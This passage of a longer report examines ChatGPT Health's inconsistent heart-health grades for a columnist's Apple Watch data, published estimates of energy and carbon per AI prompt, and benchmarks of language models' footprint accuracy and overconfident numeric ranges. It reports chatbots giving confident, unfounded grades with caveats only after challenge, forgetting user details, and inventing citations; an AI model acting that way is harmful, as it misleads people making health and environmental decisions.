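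The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* reprints the column. Fowler connected ten years of Apple Watch records to ChatGPT, containing 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. He first asked for recommendations and warning signs, and got advice to talk to his doctor about a rise in his resting heart rate, along with praise for his sleep and activity. He then asked for "simple scores for heart health and longevity" and got an F.

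When he questioned the grade, the chatbot apologised and described it as a "blunt, heuristic readout from device-only data", a useful caveat that came only after he objected. The chatbot also offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records. He did so, asked for a single grade from A to F for his cardiovascular health over the decade, and got a D. MedCity News gives a longer version of this request, in which he also asked for component scores and an overall evaluation of his longevity. Both the data and the wording were different this time, so it is impossible to tell which of them changed the grade.

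Later he repeated the question and got a C, and further repeats ranged from F to B. That range spanned four of the five American school grades (A, B, C, D and F). In some conversations the chatbot lost track of his age, his gender or recent vital signs, and sometimes it left his blood tests out of the analysis. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave him a C at first and between C and B− on repeats, which is much more consistent, though consistent answers can all contain the same mistake.

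Both chatbots may have done so, because both relied on the watch's figure for VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. The watch only estimates VO2 max; a proper measurement requires a treadmill and a mask. Apple says it has validated its cardio fitness measures, but independent researchers have found the estimates too low by 13% on average. With that error, someone with a true value of 40 (in millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute) would see about 35 on the watch. Claude gave Fowler a D+ for VO2 max.

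ChatGPT also emphasised heart-rate variability, another noisy measurement. When Fowler had it chart his resting heart rate, the line jumped each time he had bought a new watch, which suggests that part of the "notable increase" in the first reply may have come from the devices. Like a footprint figure, the grade was based on uncertain input but came with no indication of that uncertainty.

Fowler's doctor rejected the F and said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to disprove the grade. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called the analysis "baseless" and said the tool was not ready to give medical advice. The doctor did order another blood test, which included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease that neither chatbot had suggested checking. MedCity News asks whether Fowler needed the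 test or whether the doctor ordered it out of caution and to reassure himself, in which case the baseless grade led to the test.

The companies said their products don't diagnose and aren't meant for clinical assessment. OpenAI could not reproduce the large swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and it promised to make responses more stable before opening the product to everyone. Anthropic said that chatbots' outputs naturally vary.

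OpenAI's explanation points to a problem that more consistent grades would not fix. There is no standard A-to-F scale for cardiovascular health, so the model has to invent one each time, including how much VO2 max counts against cholesterol or blood pressure. Like the system boundary of a footprint, this weighting determines what the result measures, and users rarely see it. Asking ten times and taking the middle grade would remove some of the randomness, but users still wouldn't know what the grade measures. Both chatbots were able to decline a question, since neither would estimate the age at which Fowler might die, but both gave a grade.

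### How far one test goes

Even without doctors' assessments, Fowler's test shows that at least some of the answers were wrong, because grades of F and B for the same heart over the same decade can't both be right.

Fowler's case can't show how common such failures are. He doesn't report how many times he asked or how often each grade came up. Even if he were a randomly chosen user, one failure in one person would fit any failure rate from 2.5% to 100% at the 95% confidence level. He also wasn't chosen at random, since columnists tend to write up results that surprise them.

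Success stories have the same weakness. Alongside Fowler's experience, MedCity News describes that of the daughter of Amy Gleason, an adviser to the US agency that runs Medicare. The daughter, who has a rare autoimmune disease, could not join a trial of a new cell therapy because her records listed ulcerative colitis. She uploaded the records to ChatGPT Health and asked for another trial. It returned the same one and suggested that she had a milder form of colitis that would not exclude her. It also found an old biopsy note, which her mother said everyone had missed, recommending a check for autoimmune disease.

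Gleason told the story at an industry event, and MedCity News reports neither a doctor's confirmation of the new diagnosis nor a decision by the trial. Even if the story is accurate, it doesn't contradict Fowler, because a tool can be good at finding an overlooked line in a thick medical file and still be bad at grading heart health. Fowler liked using ChatGPT Health to plot his data and to answer narrow questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children.

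Repeated press coverage can also make one test look like several. MacRumors, MedCity News and The Philadelphia Inquirer all draw on the same column, as does *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. The entry, whose text is labelled "AI generated", classes the test as an AI incident and describes the grades as diagnoses. The number of such entries depends partly on how often journalists test chatbots, so it is an imperfect measure of how often chatbots fail.

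The pizza answer is also a single case, but it supports firmer conclusions about causes. A reader who has the Wizard's prompt can connect the zero-width ranges to one line of instructions and predict that such ranges will recur whenever only one database has a value. Nobody outside OpenAI can connect the F heart-health grade to its cause in this way.

### What OpenAI has changed since January

OpenAI has since changed the product that Fowler tested. According to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the company opened the feature on 23 July to adults in the United States, including those on the free plan. ChatGPT can now use connected health data in any conversation, with the user's permission, instead of only in a separate area. It also runs on newer models, GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant is better at explaining uncertainty and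 asking for missing context, neither of which the earlier product did when it gave the F grade.

OpenAI also reports that physicians tested the product extensively with connected data before its release. According to the announcement, its health evaluations assess qualities such as accuracy, safety, completeness and whether answers refer people to a doctor when needed. OpenAI had promised more stable responses before a wide release, but the announcement does not list consistency between repeated answers among these qualities or give figures for it. No one seems to have published a repeat of Fowler's test, so the swings may have shrunk or disappeared without anyone outside the company confirming it.

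Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports the figures OpenAI did give at the launch. Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president for health products, said that in the company's evaluations, its latest models correctly recommended emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoided sending people there needlessly 99% of the time. Those results are impressive, and the decision matters more than a letter grade. But it is a choice between two actions, and most test cases have an agreed right answer, which a score for a decade of heart health lacks.

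The same week, a man in Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lung the year before. He asked the court to halt the health product until independent evaluators find it safe. Alexander replied that it is an oversimplification to treat chatbots as the only explanation for people's medical decisions.

Since 28 September, users have been able to select a chart, metric or record and get a personalised explanation, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). GPT-6 models took over in ordinary chats in October. Since its launch, the feature has also begun to interpret data unprompted. ChatGPT may send an update when it detects a new trend in Apple Health data, according to OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*. A new watch could cause a jump in the readings, which ChatGPT might mistake for a change in the user's health. The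 page still describes the feature as not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

The feature reached Android phones in late November (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*). OpenAI now warns users that consumer trackers can misread sleep and heart data, according to *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026). Topol raised a similar objection in January. How many people see the warning will depend on whether it appears beside the metric or only in the help pages.

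## Comparison of published estimates: the energy and carbon behind one AI prompt

There are at least a dozen published estimates of the electricity used by a chatbot prompt, ranging from 0.1 to 150 watt-hours (Wh). A watt-hour is a thousandth of a kilowatt-hour, enough to run a 10-watt LED bulb for six minutes. When a chatbot repeats one of these figures, its answer depends on the assumptions behind that estimate, which it usually doesn't mention.

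### From 3 watt-hours to 0.3

Alex de Vries calculated the figure of about 3 Wh in 2023. According to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), he based it on the specifications of Nvidia's A100 chips, a GPT-3.5 size of 175 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), and assumptions about prompt and answer length. Many people know the figure as the claim that a ChatGPT question takes ten times the energy of a Google search.

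In 2025 the research group Epoch AI recalculated the figure for GPT-4o and got about 0.3 Wh per prompt. Its analysts assumed newer H100 chips and a model that uses only about 100 billion parameters at a time. Like de Vries, they had no measurements of ChatGPT's energy use.

The companies' own figures followed within months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh and about 0.3 mL of water, but he did not explain what he had counted. In July the French company Mistral published a life cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model and reported that a 400-token answer accounted for 1.14 g CO2e and 45 mL of water. Elsworth and colleagues at Google reported in August that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh and 0.26 mL of water and emitted 0.03 g CO2e. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*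 (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) added a modelled median of 0.31 Wh in September.

All of these figures describe models that the companies have mostly replaced, but providers don't seem to have published newer ones. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, still had to use the 2025 figures as benchmarks in November. Anthropic had published no figure per prompt or per token by August, according to The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*.

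De Vries's 2023 estimate of 3 Wh and the later estimate of 0.3 Wh could both have been reasonable when they were made, because the energy used per prompt can fall quickly. Google reports that the energy for its median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies a starting point of about 8 Wh. A chatbot that gives either estimate without a date leaves out information the user needs.

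### What moves the figure

Google's paper gives two energy figures for the same prompt. The lower one, 0.10 Wh, covers only the AI chips while they are working, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres. The higher one, 0.24 Wh, covers the whole fleet and adds the ordinary processors and memory beside the chips, machines on standby, cooling and power conversion. Neither figure includes training the model, the internet connection or the user's phone.

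Energy per prompt also depends on how busy the hardware is. Batching requests spreads the energy over more answers, but some benchmarks run one request at a time. Elsworth and colleagues found two published measurements of the same open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, that differ by a factor of six, at about 1.7 and 0.28 Wh per prompt (580 and 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour). EcoLogits, an open-source calculator, gives 1.83 to 6.95 Wh for an answer of only 50 tokens, so even its lowest value is several times what Google reports for a typical prompt.

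Longer answers use more energy, almost in proportion to their length. When Oviedo and colleagues modelled queries 15 times longer than usual, as happens when a model reasons at length before replying, the median energy per query rose 13-fold to 3.91 Wh.

Carbon estimates also depend on the emissions factor used for electricity. Google multiplied the prompt's energy use by 94 g CO2e per kilowatt-hour, a "market-based" factor that includes credit for the clean power the company buys. The average for the grids its data centres draw on was 345 g. Using that average, and the same 0.01 g for manufacturing the hardware, gives about 0.09 g per prompt, three times the published figure.

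Google's water figure covers only cooling at the data centre. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* that researchers put the real figure far higher once they count the water that power plants use.

The type of average also matters. Oviedo and colleagues give a median of 0.31 Wh, yet they calculate that a billion queries a day need 0.7 GWh, which is a mean of 0.7 Wh each. A minority of long queries raises the mean but barely changes the median. Google calculated its "median" differently. Its researchers worked out the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. If 60% of prompts went to a small model averaging 0.24 Wh and 40% to a large one averaging 2.4 Wh, this method would report 0.24 Wh, although the mean over all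 prompts would be 1.1 Wh.

Google chose the median so that a few extreme prompts would not distort the picture of typical use. That is fair for someone who asks a typical question, but anyone who wants a total needs the mean, because the total is the mean multiplied by the number of prompts.

### Estimates from 2026

Garland and Heneghan simulated 50,000 sample requests to a chatbot service, using public hardware data and four model designs based on open-weight systems. The median request used 0.297 Wh and the mean was 0.797 Wh. General chat averaged 0.26 Wh, reasoning tasks 1.6 Wh and "deep problem solving" 5.5 Wh. The most demanding tenth of requests used 58% of the electricity.

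Their median is close to the figures from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. They call this reassuring because they did not tune the model to match. But they took several inputs from the Microsoft paper, including the share of maximum power that servers draw and the allowances for cooling and spare capacity, so the match with Microsoft's 0.31 Wh is weaker evidence than it looks. The mix of tasks is also illustrative, and a different mix would give a different median. The third decimal in 0.297 is poorly supported too, because the model's predicted speeds were within a factor of two of measured speeds in 12 of 13 tests.

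Climate scientist Zeke Hausfather instead based his estimate on logs of his own use. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which breaks a task into steps and calls the model repeatedly. Those prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, 96% of which were text the agent had already processed and was re-reading. He estimated that each prompt used about 150 Wh (range 60 to 290 Wh), roughly 600 times as much as a median chat prompt.

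The token counts are exact, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from converting them to energy. Hausfather assumed that re-reading a token takes 10% of the energy of processing a new one, because AI companies price the two at roughly that ratio, and he tried 1% and 25% as bounds. He also compared three published conversion methods. He says he uses AI more heavily than most people.

| Source | Date | What the figure describes | Energy per prompt |
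|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries | 2023 | GPT-3.5 prompt, calculated from outside | about 3 Wh |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | typical GPT-4o prompt, calculated from outside | about 0.3 Wh |
| Altman | June 2025 | "average" ChatGPT query, method unknown | 0.34 Wh |
| Elsworth and colleagues | August 2025 | median Gemini text prompt, measured by Google | 0.24 Wh |
| Oviedo and colleagues | September 2025 | median query to a large model, modelled | 0.31 Wh |
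| The Climate Brink | August 2026 | one heavy user's prompts to a coding agent | about 150 Wh (60 to 290) |
| Garland and Heneghan | November 2026 | simulated mix of tasks | 0.30 Wh median, 0.80 Wh mean |

### CLEER: a range for closed models

Outsiders can measure an open model's energy use by running the model on their own hardware, but they cannot do this with closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. The Sustainable AI Group tries to estimate the energy use of closed models with CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), which it released on 29 September 2026.

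The group ran more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 tests. It varied the chips, the number of requests per batch and how the software split a model across chips. It then matched each closed model to the open models with the most similar observed performance, and used the open models' power measurements to estimate the closed model's energy per token. This produces a distribution, so the group can give a range.

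Outsiders can't meter Gemini's energy use because it runs on Google's own chips. The group instead starts from Google's published figure for chip energy, adds assumptions about how Google deploys the models, and uses a Monte Carlo simulation to account for the uncertainty. CLEER therefore isn't an independent check on Google's 0.24 Wh. The group also calibrates its estimates against the few other figures that providers have disclosed, so errors in those could carry over too.

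CLEER's comparisons between models are probably more reliable than its absolute values, because many of the errors are shared across models. For the same task, energy use can differ by a factor of more than 30 depending on the model. With the same model, a typical agentic session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy agentic session used more than 100 times as much. The cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use in about one in five comparisons, so inferring energy from prices, as Hausfather partly does, calls for some caution.

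The group found no meaningful link between a model's release date and its energy use. Google's 33-fold improvement does not necessarily contradict this, because Google followed one app as it changed the models behind it, while CLEER compares models processing the same number of tokens. A wordier model would use more energy in practice than this comparison shows.

For the same computing, the default settings in Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* give about nine times as much carbon from electricity as Google's figures. The dashboard assumes on-site gas generation at 640 g CO2e per kilowatt-hour, and a data centre that draws 1.45 units of electricity for every unit its computers use. Google's equivalents are 94 g and 1.09. Users can change both dashboard settings, but most probably won't.

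Nobody outside the companies can check how often CLEER's ranges contain the true value, because the companies keep the necessary measurements private. The group says it will replace its estimates if the companies publish trustworthy ones.

### Berget AI: the same request in Sweden and Texas

Berget AI, a Swedish company, sells access to open models that it runs on its own servers. In October it released a method for calculating the emissions of each request, which it developed with researchers from the Stockholm Environment Institute and two non-profits, WattTime and Klimatkollen. According to Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026), a typical request to Kimi K3, a large open model, emits about 0.4 g of CO2 in Sweden and about 3.2 g in Texas. The company has a commercial interest in that result because it sells AI services from Swedish data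 centres, but it has published its code and assumptions.

The typical request has 5,000 tokens of input and 387 of output, and uses about 4 Wh in either place. That is 17 times Google's median, but the request is probably much longer than a casual question. The method includes emissions from making the hardware, at about 1,000 kg of CO2 per chip, and leaves out training because self-reported training figures vary by 50% either way.

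In Sweden, where electricity causes only about 8 g CO2e per kilowatt-hour, 89% of the footprint comes from making the hardware, while in Texas 90% comes from electricity. The Swedish figure therefore depends largely on how hardware is counted. The method assigns no manufacturing emissions to refurbished chips, so if the same request ran on refurbished chips in both places with the same energy use, Sweden's 0.38 g would drop to about 0.04 g, and Texas would emit around 70 times as much as Sweden instead of 8.5 times.

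Berget AI gives 3.2 g per request for Texas and 2.5 g for Germany, although it lists nearly the same grid emissions for both, at 333 g and 337 g per kilowatt-hour. At 4 Wh per request, the Texas grid figure gives only 1.3 g, less than half of the 2.9 g that the company attributes to electricity there. Cooling probably accounts for most of the difference, because the release says that data centres in hot climates may draw up to 1.8 times the electricity that their computers use. Multiplying by 1.8 brings the electricity part to 2.4 g, and rounding in the "about 4 Wh" could explain much of the remaining gap.

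An earlier version of the release, which journalists received under embargo, gave 3.9 g for Texas and 1.2 g for Ireland. After reviewing its grid data sources, the company corrected these to 3.2 g and 1.6 g on the day of publication. The Irish figure rose by a third, although the request, model and hardware were the same.

A larger revision may follow, because the published figures use each grid's average emissions and the company planned to add marginal figures in November. Marginal figures estimate the emissions from additional demand, and the company warned that they may significantly change the result for Sweden. The popular claim about emails also got the distinction between average and marginal emissions wrong.

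### What reaches the user

Most people will meet these estimates second-hand, in an article or a chatbot's answer, and retelling introduces errors. Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?* reports Hausfather's result as 150 kilowatt-hours per prompt, which is a thousand times too high and equals about five days of electricity for an average American home. The same sentence calls this 600 times a chatbot query, a ratio that would be correct for 150 watt-hours. It also describes the figure as his median prompt, but it is a mean, because he divided a total by the number of prompts.

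*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for running AI on local devices, errs in the opposite direction. Its table lists a server drawing 5,600 watts for 2.2 seconds and gives the energy as 3.42 milliwatt-hours, but the correct product is 3.42 watt-hours. A chatbot could quote either source accurately and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Writers also continue to present old figures as current. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, wrote in October that an ordinary chatbot answer uses "about a third of a watt-hour", citing 2025 figures from Altman, Google and Epoch AI. In the same month, *Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection* (2026) used an estimate of 0.42 ± 0.13 Wh for a short GPT-4o query to argue that its method is more efficient. The margin makes the estimate look careful, but it does not cover newer models.

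*GPTFOOTPRINT* (Graves, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that adds a footprint panel to ChatGPT. The panel converts a user's running total into hours of light-bulb use and cups of water, then into miles in a Tesla and bathtubs of water as the total grows. It also shows an "Eco Score" from 0 to 100 over a picture that gets bleaker as the score falls. A popup suggests taking a break after about every seven queries.

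To protect privacy, the extension doesn't read the queries, so it assigns each one 2.9 Wh of energy and 16.9 mL of water, whether the reply is one word or a long analysis. The energy figure is 12 times the one Google gave a few months later, and the water figure is 65 times Google's, though Google measured a different chatbot and counted less of the water.

The score depends on how closely spaced a user's queries are, not on how much energy they use. It drops by 7 points for a query more than an hour after the last one and by 13 points for a query within a minute, and it recovers by a point every 20 minutes. Graves and colleagues wanted to discourage people from relying on ChatGPT for everything. Six queries an hour apart leave a user with a score of about 76, while six in quick succession leave 28, although the panel shows 17.4 Wh in both cases.

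Nine students aged 18 to 24 used the extension for a week. They said they had learned a lot (4.1 out of 5 on average), and several felt guilty. Their total queries rose by 18.6%, from 113 to 134, mostly because one student went from 1 query to 16. With nine people, one week and no control group, the study can't show whether the panel changes behaviour.

The display may have misled at least one participant, who called the water use eye-opening because "it was more water than I drink in a regular basis". Her 29 queries that week would have used half a litre, or about two cups, at the extension's own rate, and a teaspoon and a half at Google's.

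A rating could replace numerical estimates. The AI Energy Score, a benchmark hosted by Hugging Face, gives models stars for their energy efficiency at a given task. For text generation, it scores models within three size classes, so a large model with many stars can still use more energy than a small one with few. A reader who takes the stars as an absolute measure could choose the model that uses more energy.

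### Do per-prompt figures inform or mislead?

Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist who writes about sustainability, thinks the figures are useful because they relieve people of a misplaced worry. In Sustainability by Numbers' *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, she deliberately uses the old, high figure of 3 Wh per question. At that rate, ten questions a day would take about 0.2% of the electricity that Britain generates per person. At 3 g of CO2 each, they would add 11 kg a year to a footprint of about 7 tonnes. Her argument would be stronger if the true figure were 0.3 Wh, but she still finds it absurd that outsiders have to argue over a factor of ten when the companies know the answer.

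In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, the blogger Andy Masley argues that the climate movement has limited time and should spend it on power plants, driving and meat. He thinks simple comparisons help people see that chatbots are a minor matter at present. He also supports more disclosure by AI companies.

Critics object partly to companies choosing which figures to publish. Sasha Luccioni, climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, complained of "selective disclosures" that hide the real impact, according to e-mc2.gr's *‘Just an unbelievable amount of pollution’*. A company that publishes only a median for text prompts does not disclose the footprint of its video generation or agents, or its total footprint.

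Total electricity use has risen while the published energy per prompt has fallen. Google's electricity use went from 31 TWh in 2024 to 43 TWh in 2025, and Joshi (2026), in *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, blames generative AI. Clubic's *+37%, malgré ses efforts, la consommation de électrique de Google explose* (2026) links the 37% increase to new data centres for AI. Joshi is probably right about the main cause, but the total also covers training and everything else Google runs, so dividing it by the number of prompts wouldn't give a fair figure for one prompt.

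Garland and Heneghan object to multiplying the energy use of a median query by the number of queries. They cite a Washington Post article that used a median query to compare 100 questions to heating a burrito. In their simulation, 100 times the median is 29.7 Wh, but the expected total for 100 queries is 79.7 Wh. The gap widens for an institution whose software makes extra model calls that nobody sees. For a university with 20,000 students, multiplying the median by the number of visible prompts gives less than a third of the modelled electricity use today. In their scenario for 2030, where agents do much more of the work, it gives about a fifteenth of the modelled use.

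Even with this correction, Ritchie's argument holds for a person who types questions into a chat window, because 80 Wh for 100 questions is under 1% of the 12,000 Wh that Britain generates per person each day. The argument doesn't extend to agents. Hausfather's average day with Claude Code took about 3,000 Wh, a quarter of Britain's daily generation per person. He calls the small chat figures "basically right" but says they no longer match how AI is used, and he compares counting prompts to measuring driving by the number of trips.

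A chatbot could reasonably answer "a few tenths of a watt-hour for a short text question, several for a long reasoning task, and perhaps a hundred or more for a job you hand to an agent". Answering "0.24 Wh" alone is worse, even though that figure comes from the most detailed measurement any provider has published. The person asking may be about to give an agent a task that takes all afternoon.

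## Benchmark tests: how accurate and how overconfident language models are with numbers

A chatbot that gives a good estimate of the energy one prompt uses may still be badly wrong about the footprint of a product or meal. Benchmark tests can show how often such errors happen, but few cover footprints. Many more measure models' stated confidence, mostly with trivia, forecasts and medical questions.

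### Good totals from wrong parts

*PCFBench* is the most direct test of footprint estimates. Its 614 expert-labelled items cover the separate skills that a product footprint requires, such as breaking the product into parts, matching each part to a database entry and extracting numbers. No single model performed best. According to Trellis' *Why AI carbon footprinting tools are prone to misleading results*, models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI estimated total footprints for 175 products from materials, chemicals, textiles and other sectors.

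In the best result for totals, 77% of answers were within a factor of two of the declared value. If the errors follow a lognormal distribution centred on that value, 95% of answers are within a factor of about 3.1, so an answer of 3 kg CO2e supports a range of roughly 1 to 9 kg. For step-by-step estimates, only 37 to 58% were within a factor of two. Under the same assumption, the factor that covers 95% of answers is then between 5 and 17, and at the worse end an answer of 3 kg supports a range of roughly 180 g to 50 kg. The declared totals are also estimates, so errors in them may explain some of the disagreement.

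Only 45 to 75% of the step-by-step footprints obeyed conservation of mass, the rule that the materials going into a product have to account for its weight. For example, a jacket weighing one kilogram can't contain 700 g of polyester and 600 g of cotton. Checking this doesn't require emission factors or a system boundary, so a footprint that fails is wrong whatever method was used.

A model can get the parts of a footprint wrong and still reach the right total. Suppose a jacket's true footprint is 10 kg CO2e, made up of 6 kg for the fabric, 1 kg for the zip and 3 kg for factory energy. A model that gives 3, 1 and 6 kg also reaches 10 kg, so its total is marked correct. But a buyer who relied on its breakdown would look for a jacket from a cleaner factory, when a different fabric would save more. The errors also may not cancel when the product changes. A longer coat with twice the fabric has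 a true footprint of 16 kg, but the model's numbers give 13 kg.

Trellis describes the same problem for an electronics maker, which might waste time finding a new supplier for a component that was never the main source of emissions. A cook who asks which ingredient to replace could make a similar mistake. A breakdown is useful only if its parts are right, but it makes the total look as if somebody had checked it.

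The researchers work for Watershed, a carbon-accounting company, and Rao, Watson and Suh (2026) describe its AI footprinting systems as proprietary commercial products. Watershed therefore benefits from evidence that general chatbots can't do the steps. However, the team released its data and scoring software and designed the test to work on specialist tools, including Watershed's own. Trellis reports no score for Watershed's tool, but it mentions that a competitor, Terrascope, claims 70% accuracy without data from suppliers. That percentage is hard to interpret without a stated margin.

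### Expert reviews and casual conversation

Comparing totals can't show whether a model explains LCA correctly. For *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, 17 practitioners reviewed eleven models' answers to 22 tasks without knowing which model wrote which answer. In 168 reviews, they judged 37% of the answers to contain inaccurate or misleading information. The rate ranged from 25% for the best models to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1, which did worse because the survey displayed its reasoning and answer as one continuous text.

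The 37% includes more than factual errors. A single mistake was enough for a poor rating, and a correct answer could count as misleading if it was explained awkwardly. According to the paper's discussion, only about one in five answers contained factual errors. Few answers had more than one reviewer, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed.

Some models invented up to 40% of the sources they cited. Reviewers found no invented citations from the Claude, Mistral, Nova and OpenAI models, and the paper concludes that these models invent less than roughly 10% of their citations. That estimate is optimistic if it rests on about ten citations per model, because finding ten genuine citations out of ten is compatible with a rate of invention as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

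The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025 or before and had to answer from memory, without tools. Current chatbots can search the web, which should make wholly invented sources rarer, so the 37% is a poor guide to what a chatbot would do today.

Li, Du and Wang (2025), in *LLM-Driven Estimation of Personal Carbon Footprint from Dialogues*, tested a setting closer to ordinary chat. Their system uses DeepSeek-V3 to identify activities in a conversation, looks up emission factors and asks for missing details. On 560 test dialogues, its average error was 39.6%, compared with 74.3% for a calculator that used keywords and fixed templates. Errors were smallest for transport (28.5%), where the main detail needed is distance. They were larger for food (42.3%) and largest for energy (65.4%), where people often don't know how much they use.

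Those percentages leave out most of the uncertainty in a real footprint. The researchers generated the dialogues from a database of emission factors, and the system searched the same database. The test therefore measures whether the system recovered the right entry and quantity, and errors in the factors themselves don't affect the score.

In the paper's sample dialogue, a system would get a perfect score for reproducing two questionable figures to the last digit. A user buys a coffee and pastry for $5 and takes a taxi for 5 km. The answer gives 5.612 kg CO2e for the café and 0.09447 kg for the taxi, which would make the snack's footprint about 60 times as large as the ride's. The taxi factor, 19 g per kilometre, is roughly a tenth of what an ordinary petrol car emits. The café factor is per New Zealand dollar, so the same pastry would be assigned a larger footprint in a more expensive café.

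Li and colleagues also had 20 people use the system, which gave its estimates with confidence bounds, and compare it with spreadsheets or online calculators. Participants finished in 12 minutes with the system instead of 28, and some liked the bounds. The system differed from the other tools in many ways, so the trial can't isolate what the bounds contributed.

### Ranges that miss too often

A range could tell a user how far to trust such numbers, if it is wide enough. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested models' ranges with FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions from Science Olympiad contests, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The models gave each range in powers of ten, and the researchers counted how often it contained the reference answer. Ranges that the models labelled 99% contained the reference answer only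 about 65% of the time.

Asking for more certainty made almost no difference to how often the ranges contained the correct value. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained it 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%.

Epstein and colleagues also used the Winkler score, which charges a range for its width and adds a penalty for missing:

score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the range misses

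Here α is the share of misses that the label allows (0.1 for a 90% range), and a lower score is better. Suppose the answer is 10⁶. In powers of ten, a range from 10³ to 10⁵ has a width of 2 and misses by 1, so it scores 2 + 20 × 1 = 22. A range from 10² to 10⁷ contains the answer and scores 5. If the label were 99%, the narrow range would score 202, because a miss should be much rarer. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the range they believe.

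Epstein and colleagues suggest that models have "tunnel" vision. On this theory, a model has a distribution of possible answers but responds as if from only a slice of it. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 90% range covers 0.9 × 65%, or 59%, and a 99% range covers 64%. That would explain why coverage barely rises with the stated confidence level. Asking many times and combining the lower and upper limits might then help, since each answer may come from a different slice. The researchers prove that this would work if the theory is right, but report no experiment with it.

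The model's token probabilities give better evidence that its stated ranges left out some of its own uncertainty. When the researchers built GPT-4o-mini's ranges from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, coverage rose to between 85% and 90%. Chat users don't normally see those probabilities.

Some of the shortfall may come from errors in the answer key. One of the paper's only four sample questions concerns the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, and the key gives 10¹³. Dividing the state's area of about 119,000 square kilometres by the area of a penny gives roughly 4 × 10¹⁴, so a sensible range around the right answer would have counted as a miss. If such errors are common, the models were less overconfident than the 65% figure implies, and coverage would level off below 100% even without any tunnel. The main tests used small, cheap models that are now old, so the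 exact figure matters less than the method.

### Widening the ranges

The paper's fix is conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to work out how much wider the ranges should be. Suppose a chatbot has given 80% ranges for nine foods with known footprints. The first step is to measure how far each true value lies outside its range, in kilograms, with a negative number if it lies inside. In order, the invented results are:

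−0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1.1

Only four of the nine ranges contained the true value. The rule multiplies the desired coverage by the number of foods plus one, rounding up if necessary. Here that gives 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, so the rule uses the eighth result, which is 0.5. Every new range therefore gets an extra 0.5 kg at each end. A range of 1.2 to 1.6 kg for a plate of pasta becomes 0.7 to 2.1 kg.

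The corrected ranges will contain the true value at least 80% of the time on average, however bad the original ranges were, provided the new foods resemble the nine old ones. In FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to the stated levels and cut the average Winkler score for 99% ranges by 59%. Correcting a 99% range requires at least 99 questions with known answers, because with fewer, the result needed for the correction would be beyond the end of the list.

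A practical version might widen each range in proportion to its width, since adding the same half-kilogram to carrots and beef would be crude. Finding the known answers is harder, because a correction fitted to one footprint database holds only for that database's system boundary. An error in the answer key, like the one for the pennies, would also carry over into the correction.

### Ranges from newer models

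Newer models do better, but their ranges are still too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked eleven models for ranges that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. The 1,000 questions were about quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's silver shortage. When the models could search news articles, the ranges from Gemini 3.1 Pro contained the right answer 79.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for Grok 4, 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, the lowest score. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than their predecessors.

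People who chat about footprints rarely specify a confidence level, and leaving it out makes the ranges worse. Without the instruction to aim for 90%, GPT-5.4's coverage dropped from 75% to 68% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 74% to 67%. Coverage was also worse for big numbers. Most models exceeded 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, but fell below 65% when it was over 100,000. (Asking for kilograms instead of grams presumably wouldn't help, since the big numbers probably belonged to harder questions.)

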